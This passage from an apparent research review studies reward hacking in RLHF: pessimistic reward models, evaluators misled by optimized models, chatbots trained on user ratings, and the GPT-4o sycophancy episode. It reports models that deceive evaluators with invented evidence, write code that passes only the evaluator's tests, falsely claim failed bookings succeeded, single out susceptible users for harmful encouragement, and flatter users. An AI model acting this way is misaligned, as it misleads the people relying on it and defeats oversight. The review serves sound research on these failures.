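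The table gives the highest accuracy at any n from 1 to 512, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on school mathematics. But choosing the most familiar answer, without using the reward, did nearly as well there and better on both harder benchmarks. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model chose a wrong answer more than 98% of the time at n = 512, and combining it with the penalty gave only about half the benefit of the penalty alone.

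Familiarity can work this well because a model's typical answers are often its better ones. The tasks also required a particular answer format. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 drafts was a long, wrong answer that ignored the format. The penalty moved that answer to 996th place and moved a short, correct one from 976th to first.

On school mathematics, accuracy at n = 512 rose with the weight of the penalty, from 72.5% at a weight of 0.2 to 76.0% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8. More accurate prediction networks tended to work less well, because they could also predict the features of unusual answers.

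### More conservative training, followed by more reward hacking

Sahoo and colleagues studied what happens when a conservatively trained policy continues to train online. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three penalty strengths. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems to maximize the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and checked its answers for correctness.

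| Offline penalty β | Reported damage | Disagreement among reward models | Distance from reward-model training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | About 0.175 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | Between the other two |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | About 0.163 |

The paper concludes that stronger conservatism reduces the variety of a policy's answers, pushes them outside the reward models' training distribution, and so creates errors the policy can exploit. Its measurements contradict the claim about the training distribution, since the most conservative policy's answers were closest to the training data. The paper acknowledges this in its analysis and suggests that low variety causes the disagreement instead, but its conclusion repeats the original explanation.

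The evidence for lower variety is also weak. The three policies had nearly identical entropy (0.81 to 0.82), a measure of how varied their choices are. The most conservative policy's entropy even rose slightly during online training. According to a proposition in the paper, entropy falls or stays level as β rises, but the proof in the appendix leads to the opposite result.

The damage figures also have problems. Sahoo and colleagues divide the learned and true rewards by the sizes of their starting values, subtract the true reward from the learned one, and add up the positive differences over training. A rise of 0.5 in learned reward therefore counts as 50 if the reward started at 0.01, but as 0.5 if it started at 1. The three policies can start from different values, so their damage figures may not be comparable. The difference was negative for most of the training, reaching about −3 million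 for the least conservative policy, so the damage figures leave out most of the training. Sahoo and colleagues interpret a negative difference as a sign that the learned reward was too high, but by definition it means that the normalized learned reward was below the normalized true reward.

Sahoo and colleagues also made the online KL penalty proportional to the offline β. If other conditions were equal, the most conservative policy trained online under a penalty 7.7 times as strong as the least conservative policy's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of offline training. Three damage figures would also fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

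Even if the result is real, it doesn't contradict the experiments with penalized rewards, because the online stage maximized the average of the three reward models with no deduction for disagreement. Pessimism had affected only the policy's starting point, and starting from a cautious policy doesn't correct the reward used in later optimization.

### Whether the fall stopped or only came later

The studies applied very different amounts of pressure:

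| Experiment | Most optimization tested | True score with pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, best-of-n | 12,500 drafts, 8.4 nats | No fall |
| Coste and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 3,000 steps | Fell without a KL penalty, but not with a small one |
| Xu and colleagues, reinforcement learning | KL divergence of 114 | Good at the end of training |
| Yu and colleagues, best-of-n | 512 drafts, 5.2 nats | Ended 1.5 points below its peak on school mathematics and 7.5 below on BigBench-Hard |

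Fisch and colleagues used a validation set to choose the penalty strength and the best point in training. Their main comparison is therefore between policies selected this way, and it doesn't show what further optimization would do. Sahoo and colleagues plot the difference between normalized rewards instead of accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether their policies got worse at mathematics.

In most of Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the estimated divergence stayed below 150. They computed this estimate by averaging half the square of log(π/π_init), where π_init is the initial policy. If the formula is applied to whole answers, as they write it, an estimate of 150 implies a true divergence of at most about 17 nats.

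Their results suggest that pessimism delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The gold score did not fall through 8.4 nats of best-of-n, but it did when reinforcement learning optimized the same kinds of pessimistic reward without a KL penalty. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on school mathematics as improving steadily with n, yet their table shows a small drop from the peak. That drop could be the start of a decline, or it could appear only because the peak is the highest of several noisy measurements. Xu and colleagues' result is more encouraging, but they measured the win rate only once, at the end of training, so it could have been rising, level or already falling.

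### What pessimism cost

A pessimistic optimizer can miss improvements by rejecting good unfamiliar answers or by making smaller changes than the evidence justifies. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to the already pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, presumably because the penalty excluded good policies that the pessimistic reward alone would have allowed. Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method on similar grounds. It kept the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original policy. This prevented the decline, but the method seldom beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

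In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, pessimism hurt performance when the bias in the data happened to agree with the gold model, and hurt it little or not at all when the data had no added bias. Coste and colleagues found that their small KL penalty did not notably hurt performance, and their ensembles usually beat single reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' later theorem on averaging reward models gives one reason to expect this, since the benefit of averaging can offset losses from caution.

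These comparisons probably understate how much improvement is lost to caution, because the alternative was usually an ordinary learned reward, which is also imperfect. A stricter comparison would be with selection by the true reward. On the mathematics problems, for example, researchers could count how often at least one of the 512 drafts was correct. The difference between that figure and 81.1% would be the improvement lost to reward errors and caution together.

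### A test against a strong optimizer

A convincing test would have to let the optimizer find answers that the reference policy would almost never write. Researchers could train a separate model to search for high penalized scores, as Zhang and colleagues did when they attacked an ordinary reward model. The search would continue until the penalized score stopped rising, and researchers would measure the true score along the way. They would have to fix the penalty strength and any stopping rule beforehand, without looking at the true score. The true score would have to come from people or checkable answers, since another reward model might share the first one's mistakes. The optimized policy would also have to do better than the reference policy, because otherwise a penalty that forbade every change would pass.

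None of the studies meets this standard. Best-of-n can select only from what the original policy writes, and 512 or even 12,500 drafts is a modest search. Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning went further, but it needed a KL penalty that they chose using the gold score. Fisch and colleagues knew which bias their ensemble had to resist. Sahoo and colleagues did not penalize the reward during online training.

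Xu and colleagues came closest to testing a strong optimizer, since their policy optimized the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty and ended far from the reference policy, at a KL divergence of 114. But the policy had only a billion parameters, the reward model had been trained against best-of-64 sampling, which has a divergence of only 3.2 nats, and another language model judged the summaries. They could extend the experiment by training larger policies for longer against the same fixed reward and asking people to judge summaries from several stages of training. A win rate that held until the pessimistic reward stopped rising would be much stronger evidence than one good result at a single divergence.

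## Studies of people and deployed products that optimize recorded approval

In most of the experiments so far, a program or another network stood in for the people whose values were at stake. Studies with real people can also show what happens when the judgments themselves are wrong, if researchers can check them. These studies are small, but they can isolate a cause. Deployed products show whether the failure happens in practice, but their developers often change several things at once, so it is hard to tell what caused the harm.

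### Summaries that readers could see were bad

Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies to different degrees against one version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization produced better summaries. With stronger optimization, the labelers' preference fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated.

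The most heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the reference policy. Its summary of a Reddit user's post about wanting to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a misspelled plea for help. Its summaries of other posts reused many of the same odd phrases. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, but they were obviously badly written.

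The labelers' judgment was therefore sound, but the reward model had learned from too few summaries, covering too narrow a range. New comparisons that included the strange summaries would have exposed the mistake.

### Wrong answers that evaluators approve

People may miss errors in harder tasks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on problems with known answers. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

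The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from the original model or the optimized one.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
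|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that both models got wrong, so a change in which problems the models failed does not explain the rise. The evaluators also tried at least as hard with the optimized model. The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the optimized model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

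The original reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. The optimized model argued more consistently, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. In the programming task, the optimized model's code was harder to read, so the students evaluating it relied more on testing. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

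As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment doesn't fully separate wrong judgments from a reward model's mistakes in learning them. The judgments behind the first row came from people without a time limit, and the programming reward wasn't learned from people. It used a few simple tests, as the evaluators tended to, and agreed with their verdicts nearly as well as they agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63). But in the reading task, the evaluators accepted most of the optimized model's wrong answers, so most new labels on those answers from the same people under the same conditions would have reinforced the error.

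*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### Users who reward harmful advice

Unlike paid raters, who usually judge answers to other people's questions, users judge answers to their own. A user may want reassurance more than accuracy, and a model can learn what kind of person it is talking to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. In each round, the latest version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model talked to these users, and the researchers trained it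 on the users' positive and negative ratings.

The model began with safety training and behaved well in most settings, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to get good ratings. In simulated therapy, it encouraged drug use, violence or theft when users wanted approval for them. When a booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had succeeded, because the simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it.

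In another version of the therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average ratings might not reveal this. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the other 98% only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice earns 98% approval, and a model that tells the two groups apart earns 100%, so a developer who watches only the average will see a small improvement.

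Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data, but harmful behavior remained common even when these made up 75% of it. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about having completed bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

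New feedback arrived in every round of this experiment, so a frozen record did not cause its failure. Fresh judgments had largely repaired the reward in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, where the gold model's labels were correct by definition, but in this experiment they rewarded the harmful behavior. However, the researchers here had instructed the simulated users to reward it, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. Their results show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common those users are. Cost and possible harm kept the researchers from repeating the experiment with real people.

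People sometimes reward answers that may be bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compares people's reactions to sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. Participants who received sycophantic answers rated them higher in quality and trusted the AI more. They also felt more strongly that they were in the right in a conflict, and were less willing to repair it. The study gives better evidence about people's reactions than a simulation can, but it doesn't test what a model learns from those reactions.

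Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs, or in which users left moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

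Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom observe what users did afterward. Some users reported regret after sending messages that Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But the researchers acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect other users simply wanting to defer to an adviser. They also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for harm.

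### The GPT-4o update that users liked in testing

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by validating doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

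The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it also says user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

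In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account reports results from training the model without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem that data caused.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the model, and the results suggested that they liked it. Because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial if users approve of flattery.

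Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were not specifically testing for sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because the user trials were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

### Heart reactions and watch time

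Other developers continued to train on user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at Meta that rewarded answers likely to receive a heart emoji, or "Love Reaction". The team chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return the following week.

A reward model trained on a million examples made predictions that had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love Reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was then trained with this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on the Love Reaction reward raised the rate of Love Reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%.

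Users reacted as the reward model predicted, but Love Reactions were an incomplete measure of a good answer. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and too much optimization led it to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Helpfulness and safety scores both fell, and helpfulness fell more when the Love Reaction reward had the larger weight. The reward model tended to give justified refusals low scores because users seldom respond to them with a Love Reaction. Han and colleagues say that this reward needs to be used with other checks, since alone it would mainly measure a positive tone.

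About one message in 1,000 received a Love Reaction, so a 28% increase means about one extra Love Reaction for every 3,600 messages. The test was large enough to show that the change increased Love Reactions, but it gives little information about whether the many users who didn't react were better off.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, argues that users' reactions reflect their real preferences, so training on them reduces the risk of reward hacking. In live tests, training on those reactions raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for a reward model. Using the reactions directly removes one source of error, because the system no longer depends on a network's predictions of what users will do. But the report measures success by watch time, video views and time in the app, so a system that kept people watching videos they later regretted would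 also look successful.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

An audit of Twitter, now called X, found a difference between what holds people's attention and what they say they want. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet.

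When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. They rated engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political ones. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking.

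Because each user saw both sets, differences between users can't explain these results. The comparison also accounts for whom people chose to follow. But it measures the effect of the whole ranking system, so it can't show how much any one engagement signal contributed. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Milli and colleagues also studied reactions to individual tweets rather than lasting changes in attitude.

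### Why more judgments can make a shared mistake worse

Suppose 41% of raters would accept a certain wrong answer, the rate for the original reading model in the first row of the table of results from Wen and colleagues. A developer can reduce the problem by asking more people and using the majority verdict. If 65% would accept it, as with the optimized model, asking more people makes the verdict worse:

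| Raters per answer | Majority accepts it, if 41% of raters would | Majority accepts it, if 65% of raters would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 65% |
| 11 | 27% | 85% |
| 101 | 3% | 99.9% |

This calculation treats all wrong answers as equally persuasive, but some fool almost everyone and others almost no one. Optimizing for approval favors the persuasive ones.

Pessimism has the same weakness. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 raters approve a correct answer, so the lower confidence bound on its approval rate is about 59%. A persuasive wrong answer has 65 approvals from 100 raters, and its lower bound is about 56%. A pessimistic optimizer picks the correct answer, but only because the wrong one has fewer ratings. If another 9,900 people rate the wrong answer and its approval rate stays at 65%, its lower bound rises to 64% and the optimizer switches to it. The extra ratings make the estimate of the approval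 rate more precise, but they don't measure whether the answer is correct.

Held-out accuracy won't reveal the mistake either, because the held-out labels contain the same mistake. Errors that are less systematic can also be hard to detect this way. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted labels used to train reward models of 86 million to two billion parameters. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the standard accuracy score.

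### Asking for better judgments

The same studies suggest that people can give good judgments when they have enough time. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The full programming tests, an average of 34 per problem, also came from people with no time limit. The control models that improved had trained on verdicts of this quality. A developer who replaces quick approval with careful checking may therefore correct an error that no number of quick judgments would.

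Training the labelers can help too. In an earlier summarization project, labelers approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and regularly commented on their work. The labelers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. This shows that the labelers learned the researchers' standard, which is useful if the standard is a good one.

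Careful judgments cost more. Wen and colleagues paid $1 to $9 for each verdict on a program, depending on whether the verdict was right and how confident the evaluator was. At those rates, 5,000 verdicts would cost $5,000 to $45,000, while Christiano and colleagues paid about $36 for 5,000 comparisons of game clips. The programming students were also wrong 31% of the time even before optimization.

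AI systems could make checking easier by writing critiques, generating tests, breaking a task into smaller parts or debating each other in front of a judge. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had seldom tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. They tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. The detector had identified deliberately planted flaws in another model's programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the model they had optimized.

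Improvements in elicitation are harder to identify when no correct answer is known. Milli and colleagues reranked roughly 20 tweets per user by whether the user said they wanted to see more like each one. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this reduced anger and hostility. But most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Someone who wants people to encounter opposing views might consider the new ranking worse in that respect, even though it follows users' stated wishes more closely.

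People may also have no settled preference that a better question could uncover. In the human part of Wu's study, participants compared pieces of unfamiliar text, and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Some may have forgotten what they chose or paid little attention, and more time could help with that. Others may never have had a firm preference, so a longer and more careful procedure would partly create the judgment it records.
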